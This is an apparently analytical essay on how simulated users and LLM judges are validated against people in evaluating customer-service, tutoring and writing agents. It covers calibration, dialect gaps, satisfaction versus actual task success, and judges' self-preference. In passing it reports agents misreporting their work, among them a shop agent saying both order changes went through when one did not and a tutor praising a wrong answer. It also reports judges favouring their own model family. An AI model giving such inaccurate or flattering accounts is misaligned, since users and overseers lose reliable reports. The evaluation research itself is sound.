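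On the same assumptions, a simulator that matched people perfectly would still have a calibration error of roughly 8 points in this design. About 5 of those points come from regression to the mean and the rest from having so few tasks per level. The reported error of 15.1 points is well above that, but differences between the simulator and people account for much less than the full 15.1.

New simulated runs would settle much of this without new participants. The researchers could keep each task in its original difficulty level, run the simulator again, and compare only the new success rates with people's. Five more runs per task would take 90 conversations, and twenty per task would give much more reliable rates. If the agent succeeded in about 9% of the new runs on the hardest tasks, the simulator would still be understating the agent's success on them. If it succeeded in about 30%, the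 understatement would disappear, and the results would show only that simulated customers make the agent look better than it is.

The researchers did rerun the 18 tasks, but for another purpose. They told the simulator to be less polite, and 11 tasks moved to a different level. They took this as a sign that difficulty is sensitive to the simulator's instructions, but the same curve predicts that about 10 would move even with the same instructions. They also sorted the tasks again by the new results, so the new comparison has the same problem as the old one.

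The limitations they listed in January include the single agent, the single type of task and the use of English only, but not the sorting. In the abstract of the July version, they repeat the claim about hard and moderate tasks without addressing this objection.

### Dialect, age and country

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
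| aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| aged 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| aged 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The agent succeeded 11 points less often with AAVE speakers than with speakers of Standard American English. After adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English (p < 0.001).

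The gap between the dialects grows with age, from 8 points among the youngest participants to 12 in the middle group and 19 among the oldest. The researchers report the gap as significant in the two older groups. The oldest AAVE group had only 22 people, so the 19-point figure is imprecise. The differences between countries were not significant.

Dialect itself may not have caused the difference. The researchers kept only White participants who said they mostly used Standard American English and Black participants who said they mostly used AAVE, so the comparison can't separate dialect from other differences between the two groups. Participants also reported how they usually speak, and they may have typed differently to a shop's chatbot.

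The regression objection is weak here. All the groups did tasks from the same set of 18, and the researchers compared them with the same simulated runs, so luck in those runs can't explain why the agent did better with one group than with another. For the same reason, differences in calibration error between groups come entirely from the results with human users. The simulated success rate averages 50%, which happens to be close to the 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and far from the 39.4% for AAVE speakers.

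*Lost in Simulation* also describes simulated users as a particularly poor stand-in for Indian participants, but the evidence for this claim is weaker. The claim rests on a calibration error of 18.9 for India, compared with 17.6 for Nigeria and 15.6 for Kenya, and the significance tests cover success rates, not calibration errors. With about 40 people per country, differences of one to three points could easily be due to chance.

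The dialect result means that the outcome of checking a simulator's verdicts against people's depends on which people take part. If an agent fails more often with some groups of customers than with others, a simulator whose approval rate matches the agent's success rate with one group will be wrong about another.

### Changing the simulator's model or instructions

The researchers also ran all 115 shop tasks with four different models as the customer, keeping GPT-4o as the agent.

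| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate (average of three runs) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% ± 1.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% ± 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% ± 3.5 |

The difference of almost 9 points between the two Claude models is probably too large to be chance. A developer who changed the simulator between two tests could easily mistake such a difference for an improvement in the agent. Sonnet 4.5 may be better at following a script, but the researchers note that τ-bench's tasks may also have been in its training data.

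Giving the simulator a nationality didn't reliably bring its results closer to those of real participants. The researchers added a typical first name and a city to its instructions, such as Ramesh from Mumbai, and ran the 18 tasks again. The agent's success rate was 55.6% with the Indian personas, 51.1% with the Kenyan ones and 47.8% with the Nigerian ones, all higher than with real participants from those countries. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria. The error for India fell even though the simulated success rate moved further from the participants' 46.2%. Sorting the tasks into levels again after each change could cause this, so these shifts are not good evidence that a persona makes a simulator more or less realistic.

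### Whose fault the failures were

To find out why tasks failed, the researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty.

| Who caused the failure | Simulated customer | Human customer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 22 | 11 |
| Customer | 18 | 28 |
| Both | 1 | 5 |
| Other | 4 | 1 |

The customer was at least partly responsible for 33 of the 45 failures when people played the customer, and for 19 of 45 when simulators did. The researchers attribute this to people misunderstanding the script or following only part of it. The samples are small and the researchers labelled the failures themselves, but the difference is large.

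These figures may help explain why some participants in Zhou and colleagues' study were satisfied with failed conversations. Many of them may have departed from the script and got what they actually asked for. That study used a different agent and different participants, though, so the proportions may differ there.

The agent also left out required information or got it wrong more often with simulated customers (31.4% of conversations) than with people (12.2% to 23.6%, depending on the group). A customer can notice a missing refund amount more easily than a wrong tool call. Simulated conversations may therefore contain more failures that a customer could detect, and a simulator that catches most failures in its own conversations could miss more of those that occur with people.

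## Satisfied raters and failed tasks in Amazon's test of 25 agents

Bodhwani and colleagues at Amazon tested 25 agents in *GAUGE*, posted in September 2026, whereas Zhou and colleagues had people rate only one. They checked whether a language model rates conversations the way people do, and whether the ratings from either reveal which tasks succeeded. The models' ratings were very close to people's, but people's ratings did not reveal which tasks had succeeded.

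### What each rater could see

The agents worked on τ²-bench's retail and airline tasks, with a language model playing the customer. Several raters scored the finished conversations from 1 to 7.

Three annotators each read the same 150 transcripts. They saw the messages between customer and agent, but not the tool calls or the result of the state check. They were told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics" and warned that an agent can feel great without solving the problem. They were not asked whether the task had succeeded.

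A language model rated the same kind of transcript, with a prompt telling it to answer as an ordinary online shopper who had just finished the chat. It saw neither the tool calls nor the customer's task. It had not held the conversation itself, so it is strictly an LLM judge, but its ratings are the closest in the study to a simulated user's.

Another prompt had the model act as a supervisor deciding whether the agent was safe to release. The supervisor saw the task and the tool calls. It had to give the most weight to whether the agent followed the company's rules, then to whether it resolved the task, then to efficiency and professionalism. An agent that changed the database without the customer's confirmation was supposed to get a low score even if it was polite.

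Tasks counted as successful if they passed the state check. A language model scores part of the shop's check, but its score changed the outcome in only 4.5% of the conversations where it applied.

In one shop task, a customer named Yusuf Rossi wanted all his pending t-shirt orders changed to a purple v-neck in size S. The agent reported that both modifications had gone through, and the customer left satisfied. Twelve of the agent's 13 tool calls were correct, but one pending order was still unchanged. The annotators gave the conversation 5.5 on average, while the customer and the supervisor, which could see the tool calls, each gave it 7.

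### Close to people, no closer to success

The models' satisfaction ratings had rank correlations of 0.846 and 0.827 with the annotators', against a human ceiling of 0.85. On this evidence, a developer could use a model instead of the annotators with almost no loss.

People do not always agree with each other this closely about satisfaction. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people recruited through Prolific compared 175 pairs of dialogues and chose the one the user would find more satisfying, or a tie. Two people gave the same answer 47.4% of the time, while people and model judges agreed 59.0% of the time. Choosing between two similar dialogues is harder than scoring one on a scale, and people called far more ties than the models did. The ceiling of 0.85 in *GAUGE* is therefore specific to its three people and 150 transcripts and may not hold elsewhere.

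Claude Opus 4.8, as the shopper, ranked the conversations in nearly the same order as the annotators but rated them much more generously. Bodhwani and colleagues count a rating of 5 or more as satisfied. By that measure, Claude was satisfied with 84 of the 150 conversations and the annotators with 40. GPT-5.1 was also much more generous than people in Zhou and colleagues' study.

The annotators' ratings can be set beside the state check:

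| Annotators | Task succeeded | Task failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 17 | 23 | 40 |
| Not satisfied | 47 | 63 | 110 |
| Total | 64 | 86 | 150 |

Annotators were satisfied with 40 of the 150 conversations, but the agent had failed the task in 23 of those 40 (57.5%). The failure rate across all 150 was almost the same, at 57.3%, so the annotators' satisfaction did not help predict whether the task succeeded. Cohen's kappa between satisfaction and success was 0.00. Their ratings of tone, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would return were no better, with rank correlations with success between −0.17 and +0.09.

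The 57.5% is a wrong-approval share, meaning the share of approved tasks that had failed. The annotators approved 23 of the 86 failed tasks, a false-approval rate of 27%, and rejected 47 of the 64 successful ones, a false-rejection rate of 73%. They therefore approved only about 27% of tasks, whether or not the task had succeeded.

Simulated users can also be unhappy with completed work. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents fully completed the original task in 646 runs where a simulated user with a profile made the request. The user rated the result 3 or lower out of 5 in 25.9% of those runs.

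Validating a model against people's satisfaction shows a developer only that the model can stand in for that satisfaction. If satisfaction is unrelated to success, a model that copies it perfectly will be unrelated to success too. Bodhwani and colleagues call agreement with people's satisfaction "ranking validity" and agreement with actual success "construct validity", and argue that release practices often treat evidence for one as evidence for the other. Their study doesn't show that people are unable to spot failures, though, because the instructions steered annotators away from judging success.

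### Agents broken on purpose

The 150 transcripts came from a set in which one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ran in 12 settings. Eight were ordinary. In the other four, the researchers weakened the agent without changing its instructions or tools, for example by cutting off each message after 96 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) or by stopping the conversation after six steps.

| Setting | Success rate | Supervisor | Shopper | Annotators |
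|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight working settings, average | 65% | 4.24 | 4.67 | 4.17 |
| Messages cut at 96 tokens | 20% | 2.27 | 3.68 | 2.94 |
| Messages cut at 72 tokens, stop after 12 steps | 2% | 2.38 | 4.05 | 3.12 |
| Messages cut at 48 tokens, stop at first error | 0% | 1.65 | 3.85 | 2.69 |
| Stop after six steps | 0% | 2.70 | 4.87 | 4.64 |

The agent that stopped after six steps never completed a task, yet the annotators gave it 4.64 out of 7. Only one of the eight working settings scored higher, at 4.67. Each of the agent's messages reads as helpful, and the conversation ends before anything can visibly go wrong. The supervisor gave the same agent 2.70.

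The 150 transcripts were spread over 12 settings, so each of the annotators' averages rests on roughly a dozen conversations, and the near-first place may be luck. A more basic problem is that the annotators were not customers. A customer waiting for a refund when the chat stops will notice that it has not come, while an annotator reading the transcript sees a polite exchange that ends early. Replacing participants with annotators probably matters most in this case.

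The broken settings also account for part of the 57.3% failure rate. If the sample covered the 12 settings evenly, more than half of the 86 failures came from agents the researchers had sabotaged. Few developers would consider releasing an agent in that state, so the 57.5% figure should not be applied to ordinary agents.

The annotators rated the broken settings 3.35 on average and the working ones 4.17. Because broken agents almost always fail, this difference alone should have produced a positive correlation between satisfaction and success. But the overall rank correlation between the annotators' satisfaction and success was −0.147, slightly negative and not statistically significant. Unless the sample was very uneven, the annotators must have tended to rate failed conversations higher than successful ones within the working settings.

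This could be because the agent should refuse the customer's request in some tasks, and a customer who gets an improper refund will seem happier than one who is correctly turned down. Such refusals are common in the original τ-bench's airline tasks, and airline tasks made up 65 of the 150 transcripts. Comparing the annotators' ratings on refusal tasks with their ratings on the other tasks would test this explanation.

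### How much 40 satisfied conversations can support

A 95% confidence interval for 23 out of 40 is about 42% to 71%. Failure rates differed by only 0.2 percentage points between satisfied and unsatisfied conversations, but the interval for that difference runs from about −18 to +18 points. The sample is compatible with satisfaction being useless, modestly helpful or modestly misleading as a sign of whether the task succeeded.

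Bodhwani and colleagues report a much more decisive-looking p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁷, for a test of whether the wrong-approval share exceeds 20%, the most they think a valid release test should allow. A rater who approved conversations by tossing a coin would also exceed 20%, because 57.3% of the sample had failed. The test therefore shows that satisfaction was a poor basis for release in this sample, but it doesn't show that satisfaction was uninformative. Testing that requires comparing the wrong-approval share with the overall failure rate, and the uncertainty in that comparison is large.

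Dropping any one annotator leaves the 57.5% figure between 56.4% and 60.5%, so a single eccentric rater is not the cause. The figure is still uncertain because it comes from a small number of conversations.

### The shopper and the supervisor on 3,691 conversations

For the much larger main test, Bodhwani and colleagues collected 3,691 conversations from 25 agents built on 13 models from six providers. They ran all but one of the models at two temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. The agent failed the state check in 40.2% of the conversations.

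Of the tasks the supervisor accepted, 20.0% had failed, half the overall rate. Of the tasks that satisfied the shopper, 32.7% had failed, 0.81 times the overall rate. The shopper's satisfaction was therefore a much weaker sign of success than the supervisor's approval.

The shopper's ratings look no better than guesses on another of the paper's measures, the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful conversation has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counted as half. A perfect rater has an AUC of 1, and a rater who guesses has 0.5. The supervisor's AUC was 0.72 and the shopper's was 0.49.

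The shopper's two figures are hard to reconcile. If it gave satisfied ratings to three quarters of the conversations, which would fit its average ratings, then reducing each rating to "satisfied" or "not satisfied" would give an AUC of about 0.62. The full seven-point ratings could lower that to 0.49 only if conversations rated 7 succeeded much less often than those rated 5. More likely, the two figures describe different sets of conversations. Either way, a single satisfied rating from the shopper is weak evidence of success.

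Average ratings are more informative. Across the 25 agents, the rank correlation between the shopper's average rating and success rate is about 0.84, calculated from the figures Bodhwani and colleagues print for each agent. Their abstract's claim that satisfaction carries "essentially no information" about success fits the 150 annotated transcripts but is too strong for the larger set. The shopper saw no tool calls, but its average ratings over about 150 conversations per agent still separated most of the good agents from most of the bad ones.

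Bodhwani and colleagues also point out that 325 of the 523 airline conversations that satisfied the shopper (62.1%) had failed. The airline's state check uses no language model, so a faulty model in the check cannot have caused those failures. But without the failure rate for all airline conversations, we can't tell how well the shopper's satisfaction indicated success there.

### Weak agents, strong agents and close pairs

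To see where satisfaction overstates success, Bodhwani and colleagues rescaled the shopper's average rating to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted the agent's success rate. The results for seven of the agents show the pattern:

| Agent | Success rate | Supervisor | Shopper | Excess of satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 28% | 1.93 | 3.99 | +0.22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 2.18 | 2.71 | −0.06 |
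| Qwen3-32B, higher temperature | 37% | 2.54 | 5.60 | +0.40 |
| Qwen3-235B | 57% | 4.16 | 5.68 | +0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78% | 5.20 | 5.62 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 5.54 | 5.79 | −0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, higher temperature | 87% | 5.00 | 5.97 | −0.04 |

The excess is largest among the weaker agents and close to zero for the strongest. This is partly arithmetic, because subtracting a high success rate leaves less room for an excess. Comparing particular agents is more informative. Qwen3-32B completed 37% of its tasks and DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 78%, but the shopper rated them almost the same, while the supervisor's ratings differed by more than two and a half points.

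A high failure rate alone does not produce the excess. Llama-3.3-70B succeeded about as rarely as Qwen3-32B, but the shopper disliked it. An agent also seems to need a pleasant manner to fool a reader who cannot see its tool calls.

With Opus 4.8 as the supervisor, it ranked the 25 agents well overall, with a rank correlation of 0.94 with their success rates. It preferred the worse agent in 0.9% of the 211 pairs whose success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, but in 31% of the 87 closer pairs, where a coin toss would give 50%. A developer choosing between two versions of the same agent will usually face a close pair.

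The 31% has a wide interval, from 11.6% to 50.0%, because many of the pairs share an underlying model. Some of the 31% must come from noise in the state check. Most of the success rates have a standard error of 3 or 4 points, so the measured order of two close agents is sometimes wrong. If the gaps in the close pairs are spread evenly between 0 and 10 points, a supervisor that ranked the agents by their true success rates would still appear to be wrong in roughly 15% to 20% of those pairs.

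Bodhwani and colleagues reject noise in the reference as an explanation for the result. They compared five sets of ratings and found 60 close pairs that at least one set got wrong, but only four that all five got wrong. This shows that the raters make mistakes of their own, but not that the reference order is right, so the fair conclusion is that the true error rate in close pairs is below 31%.

Averaging four supervisor models left the error at 31%, because the models tended to rank the same wrong agents too high. The error fell only when the supervisor left pairs unranked if their scores differed by no more than sampling noise. It then dropped to 14.8%, but the supervisor ranked only between 31% and 49% of the close pairs.

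### Whether a judge favours its own family

Anthropic and OpenAI models served as both agents and judges in *GAUGE*, so the judges may have favoured agents from their own model family. Bodhwani and colleagues compared two supervisors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 gave higher ratings overall, and the gap between its ratings and GPT-5.5's was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for the others. The researchers interpret this as a preference for its own family.

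There is good evidence that such preferences exist. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge whether outputs met requirements that a program could check, such as containing no commas. They compared each judge's false-approval rate on its own outputs with its rate on those of unrelated models. On a coding test, most judges had a significantly higher rate for their own outputs. GPT-5's was 20 times as high, but it judged 97% of the requirements correctly, so the ratio compares two small numbers. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the preference but did not remove it.

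*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found the same tendency in eight judges of medical answers, which on average ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves, but two older Claude models barely did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) found no sign of the tendency in the five models it tried as raters.

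A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers and found that much of the self-preference of stronger models was justified. Harmful self-preference persisted where the judge could not do the task well itself. Such a judge may also approve other models' wrong answers. When Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant.

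To test whether judges favor their own family of models, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used four families as both judges and candidates. They first compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. This obvious measurement was misleading because it mostly reflected which family wrote the better answers, with a correlation of 0.95. When they instead compared different judges on the same answers, every family received more support from its own judge than from the rest, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points.

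Bodhwani and colleagues' comparison also keeps the agents fixed and changes the judge, so the quality of the Claude agents cannot by itself explain the 0.75 points. With only two judges, however, it cannot show which of them is biased. Their table of rankings gives a hint, since it includes each agent's place by success rate:

| Average place out of 25 (1 is best) | By success rate | By Opus 4.8 | By GPT-5.5 |
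|---|---|---|---|
| Six Claude agents | 5.5 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| Three OpenAI agents | 6.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Opus 4.8 ranked the Claude agents lower than their success rates would, and both judges ranked the three OpenAI agents highest. Relative to the state check, GPT-5.5 underrated the Claude agents and Opus 4.8 underrated them less. That pattern would produce a positive difference even if Opus 4.8 had no preference for its own family.

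Unequal use of the scale could also produce this difference. All six Claude agents are fairly strong, while the other 19 include the weakest in the test. If Opus 4.8 scores good and bad agents further apart than GPT-5.5 does, its scores will exceed GPT-5.5's by more for the Claude agents, even without favouritism. The 0.75 points reflect a real disagreement between the two judges, but *GAUGE* does not establish that family preference caused it.

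The disagreement matters most when a developer uses a fixed pass mark, since a gap of three quarters of a point can decide whether an agent is accepted. It matters less for comparing agents, because the two judges' overall rankings correlated at 0.92.

### Wrong answers that pleased students

Bodhwani and colleagues looked for the same gap in conversations from *SimulatorArena* in which people worked through maths problems with an AI tutor. The participants rated their own experience. Twelve of 31 conversations (38.7%) that they rated at least 8 out of 10 ended with a wrong answer.

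In one, a student had to work out how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor correctly said that one player makes 30 passes, but then congratulated the student on a total of 165 when the right total is 330. The student gave the tutor 10 out of 10. Opus 4.8, as the supervisor, gave the tutor 1 out of 7.

About 34% of all 427 conversations ended in a wrong answer, based on the correct-answer rates that Dou and colleagues report for each tutor. Among highly rated conversations the share was 38.7% (12 of 31), so they were no more accurate than usual in this small sample. However, the confidence interval runs from about 24% to 56%, so highly rated conversations could still be moderately more accurate. The replication agrees with the result from the annotators but adds little precision.

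### Another simulated customer, and repairs that did not hold

The gap could have come from an unusually agreeable simulated customer. To check, Bodhwani and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.4 as the customer and repeated 216 shop conversations with the same tasks and agent settings.

| Model playing the customer | All conversations that failed | Failed among those the supervisor accepted | Failed among those that satisfied the shopper |
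|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 43.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 66.7% | 69.8% |

Raters were often satisfied with failed conversations, whichever model played the customer, so the result does not depend on one simulator. But in all four comparisons, approved conversations failed less often than conversations overall, which is another sign that satisfaction, even the shopper's, carried some information. Agents failed more often with GPT-5.4 as the customer, which raised the wrong-approval shares, so the researchers advise against comparing these shares between simulators. They also repeated the test of all 25 agents with GPT-5.4 as the customer, and the supervisor's ranking still had a correlation of 0.93 with success.

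The customer's manner affected satisfaction more than it affected success. The researchers gave the simulator six styles, including cooperative, impatient and terse. Anxious customers and sceptical hagglers both had a 38% success rate, but the shopper's average ratings for the two styles differed by 1.2 points. If a developer's test includes more anxious customers this month than last, satisfaction could change even if the agent hasn't.

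Bodhwani and colleagues then tried to correct the ratings. Weighting the customer styles differently to better match the human ratings raised the correlation with the reference from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used for fitting. When they left out one style at a time and tested on it, the correlation fell to 0.68, below the original 0.71. Combining the four judges did not beat the best single judge, and did worse on agents left out of the fitting.

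Recording whether the conversation had reached its normal end ranked the 12 settings of Sonnet 4.5 about as well as the supervisor did, with a correlation of 0.87 against 0.80, because the broken agents mostly failed when their conversations were cut short. Across the 25 ordinary agents, the correlation for this check dropped to 0.51, against the supervisor's 0.94, and 96.5% of the 1,485 failures were in conversations that had ended normally. Bodhwani and colleagues therefore recommend checking for a normal ending for routine changes, using the supervisor for coarse ranking, and rerunning the state check whenever the judge, the simulator or the set of agents changes.

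## Predicting the ratings of people who were tutored, wrote or shopped with an assistant

A developer can check an order database to see whether a return went through, but no such check exists for whether an explanation was clear or an email had the right tone. In tutoring, writing and shopping, the user's opinion is a large part of what a developer wants to know, so a simulator's ability to predict that opinion matters more.

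### A simulated student and a separate judge

*SimulatorArena* contains 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants, including the tutoring conversations that Bodhwani and colleagues reused. Dou and colleagues recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants were closer to ordinary users than people following a τ-bench script, because each chose a maths problem from a bank of 1,000, or a topic for an email, blog post or piece of creative writing. The conversations averaged seven or eight turns and took more than 20 minutes.

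Afterwards, participants rated the interaction from 1 to 10 and either submitted an answer to the maths problem or rated the finished document. The researchers left out 23 tutoring conversations that lasted a single turn, mostly because the tutor had given away the solution at once.

GPT-4o then took each participant's place and worked on the same task with the same assistant. In its simplest form, the simulator knew only the task and some background, such as who the email was for. A second version reasoned about the conversation before writing each message. Further versions also received a user profile, which could include:

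- what the student already understood, or how the writer wanted the document to look
- writing style, such as grammar, spelling and use of mathematical notation
- interaction style, such as how thoroughly the person answered questions, how they gave feedback and how they expressed frustration

An LLM judge, rather than the simulated user, gave the ratings. The judge was a later version of GPT-4o, which read the finished transcript and gave a score from 1 to 10. Its prompt told it to act as an expert in mathematics education or writing collaboration, while the participants had rated as learners and writers. The study therefore tests a simulator and a judge together, so a low correlation could mean that the simulated conversation went differently from the real one or that the judge used different criteria from the participants.

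### What profiles added

Dou and colleagues calculated rank correlations with the participants' ratings at three levels: single conversations, 27 groups (one for each pairing of an assistant with a level of maths difficulty or a type of document), and the nine assistants.

| Simulator | Tutoring: single | 27 groups | 9 assistants | Writing: single | 27 groups | 9 assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
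| Task only | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| With reasoning | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Reasoning, message length | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Reasoning, interaction style | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Reasoning, full profile | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

The paper's headline result, a correlation of about 0.7 on both tasks, is for the 27 groups. At that level, the best profile raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. Both gains were statistically significant, but the researchers picked the best of about ten versions using the same data, which tends to overstate the best one's performance. With only 27 groups, the 0.77 also has a wide 95% confidence interval, roughly 0.55 to 0.89.

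For writing tasks, giving the simulator a participant's full profile worked no better than giving it a range for message length based on that participant's own messages. Without a limit, the simulator wrote about 124 words per message, compared with 33 for people. Much of the profile's benefit for these tasks may come from making the simulator's messages shorter.

Profiles did not improve the ranking of tutors. The simulator without a profile already reached 0.97, and the versions with profiles scored slightly lower, although with nine assistants these differences amount to a few swapped places in the ranking.

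For single conversations, the correlations were low, staying below 0.4, but another person might not do much better. In 34 pairs of participants who had worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, the two ratings differed 85% of the time, and by more than one point 56% of the time. Their outcomes matched in 65% of the pairs, meaning that both or neither reached the right answer. Based on the published scores, the simulator with an interaction-style profile matched its participant's outcome about 69% of the time, with a kappa of roughly 0.3. On this measure, the simulator may be about as good a stand-in for a participant as another participant.

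The judge also limits how well any simulator can predict participants' ratings. Its ratings of the participants' own conversations correlated with the participants' ratings at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing across the 27 groups. The tutoring simulator's 0.77 is close to that limit, so a better simulated student could raise the correlation only a little without a better judge. The writing simulator has more room for improvement.

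### Why averages agree better than single conversations

The tutoring simulator without a profile had a correlation of 0.27 with people's ratings on single conversations, and 0.97 when the same ratings were averaged over each assistant's conversations.

A rating depends partly on the assistant's quality and partly on things specific to one conversation, such as a confusing problem or an impatient student. Let *Q* be the variance in ratings that comes from the assistant's quality, which people and simulators both register, and let *N* be the variance from everything else. Suppose that *N* is the same size for people and simulators but unrelated between them. If each average covers *k* conversations, the correlation between the two sets of averages is

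r = Q / (Q + N/k)

If *N* is three times *Q*, the correlation is 0.25 for single conversations, 0.84 for averages of 16 conversations and 0.94 for averages of 48. Each tutoring group contains about 16 conversations, and each tutor has about 47.

The formula assumes the errors are independent. If the judge consistently overrates one tutor on hard problems, more conversations of that kind will not remove the error. This could be one reason the 27 groups reached only 0.61 instead of 0.84, though some groups were small and chance could explain much of the gap.

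A developer can therefore use such averages to compare two tutors, but they offer little help in finding which students a tutor failed.

### Profiles taken from the conversations they predict

One problem is that GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same human conversation whose rating the simulation then had to predict. If a student got annoyed with a bad tutor, the profile may describe someone who expresses frustration, so the simulated student complains too. The judge is instructed to use the student's feedback as a gauge of the tutor's helpfulness, so it gives a low score. That score matches the participant's partly because the profile carried the participant's reaction into the simulation.

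Dou and colleagues say interaction-style profiles help because a student's manner shapes a tutoring session. That is plausible, but leakage would produce the same result. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers could take each profile from the participant's conversation with a different assistant. The 66 tutoring participants averaged more than six conversations each, so the data probably already exist.

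In its final experiment, *SimulatorArena* used the best simulator for each task to test 18 assistants and gave every assistant the same set of profiles. This avoids part of the problem, because the profiles could not reveal which assistant had annoyed people. The experiment also shows how far off the simulated ratings were, which a correlation does not show.

### Constant and conversation-dependent errors

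In this invented example, people rate two conversations with each of two assistants. Both simulators give ratings that are, on average, one point higher than people's.

| Conversation | People | Simulator with a constant error | Simulator with a dependent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A, first | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Assistant A, second | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Assistant B, first | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Assistant B, second | 5 | 6 | 7 |
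| Average for A | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Average for B | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The first simulator adds one point to every rating, so it still ranks the assistants correctly, and a developer who knows about the offset can subtract it. But if the pass mark is 7, assistant B would pass even though people gave it a 6.

The second simulator rates A's conversations correctly but adds two points to each of B's, perhaps because B is chattier. It therefore ranks the worse assistant first, and applying the same correction to every rating would not fix the order. Errors that vary between conversations distort the ranking less when they are unrelated to the assistant. If the simulator had instead added two points to one conversation of each assistant, both averages would have risen by one point and A would still have come first.

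Before calculating the correlations, Dou and colleagues rescaled each participant's ratings to remove differences in personal generosity. The raw averages still contain any constant error, and six assistants appear in both the human study and the final experiment:

| Assistant | Tutoring: people | Tutoring: simulated | Writing: people | Writing: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.20 | 8.66 | 8.47 | 9.06 |
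| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.98 | 8.60 | 8.53 | 9.04 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.56 | 8.56 | 8.63 | 8.98 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 7.20 | 8.08 | 8.49 | 8.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.70 | 6.48 | 8.67 | 8.82 |
| Phi-3 medium | 5.67 | 6.35 | 5.92 | 5.57 |

The simulated ratings are usually higher than the participants', by about half a point to a point. In tutoring, the error ranges from −0.22 for Llama to +1.00 for GPT-4o mini, but the participants' average ratings of the six tutors are far enough apart that the simulated ratings put them in the same order.

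In writing, the errors vary about as much, but people rated five of the six assistants within 0.2 points of each other. The simulated ratings nearly reverse the order of those five, moving Llama 3.1 8B from first to fifth and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first. However, the participants' order is weak evidence. If ratings of one assistant have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, an average of 51 ratings has a standard error of about 0.2, as large as the whole range among the five.

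This also explains why the two correlations for writing differ so much. With a full profile, the rank correlation across the nine assistants was only 0.37, but Pearson's correlation, which uses the ratings themselves instead of their order, was 0.93. People clearly disliked the two Phi-3 assistants and rated the other seven almost alike, so a simulator can get a high Pearson correlation by rating those two low, even if it puts the rest in the wrong order. If the Phi-3 assistants came last in both rankings, the rank correlation among the other seven was about −0.36, which is not distinguishable from zero with so few assistants.

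The wording of the scale is one likely source of constant error. For writing, the participants' form labelled a score of 5 or 6 "average", but the judge's prompt labelled it "good". A judge that followed its labels literally should have given lower scores than the participants. It gave most assistants higher scores, so it may overrate them by more than the table shows.

### Newer simulators on the same conversations

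All nine assistants in the human study date from 2024, and the main simulator was GPT-4o. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) used the participants' ratings to test simulators that also produce ratings. These simulators are Google's Gemma 3 models, trained on about 130,000 logged conversations between people and ChatGPT. Before each message, the simulator generates a private thought about the assistant's last response and a rating from 1 to 5. Averaged over a conversation, these ratings correlated better with the participants' ratings than those of Gemma models of the same size that were only instructed to act as users.

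In their other main test, the trained 27-billion-parameter model reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the reference ratings, against 0.42 for the untrained model. The people in those logs gave no ratings, so the reference ratings were inferred by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also generated the ratings used for training. The result therefore shows agreement with Gemini's inferences about users and is weaker evidence about users themselves.

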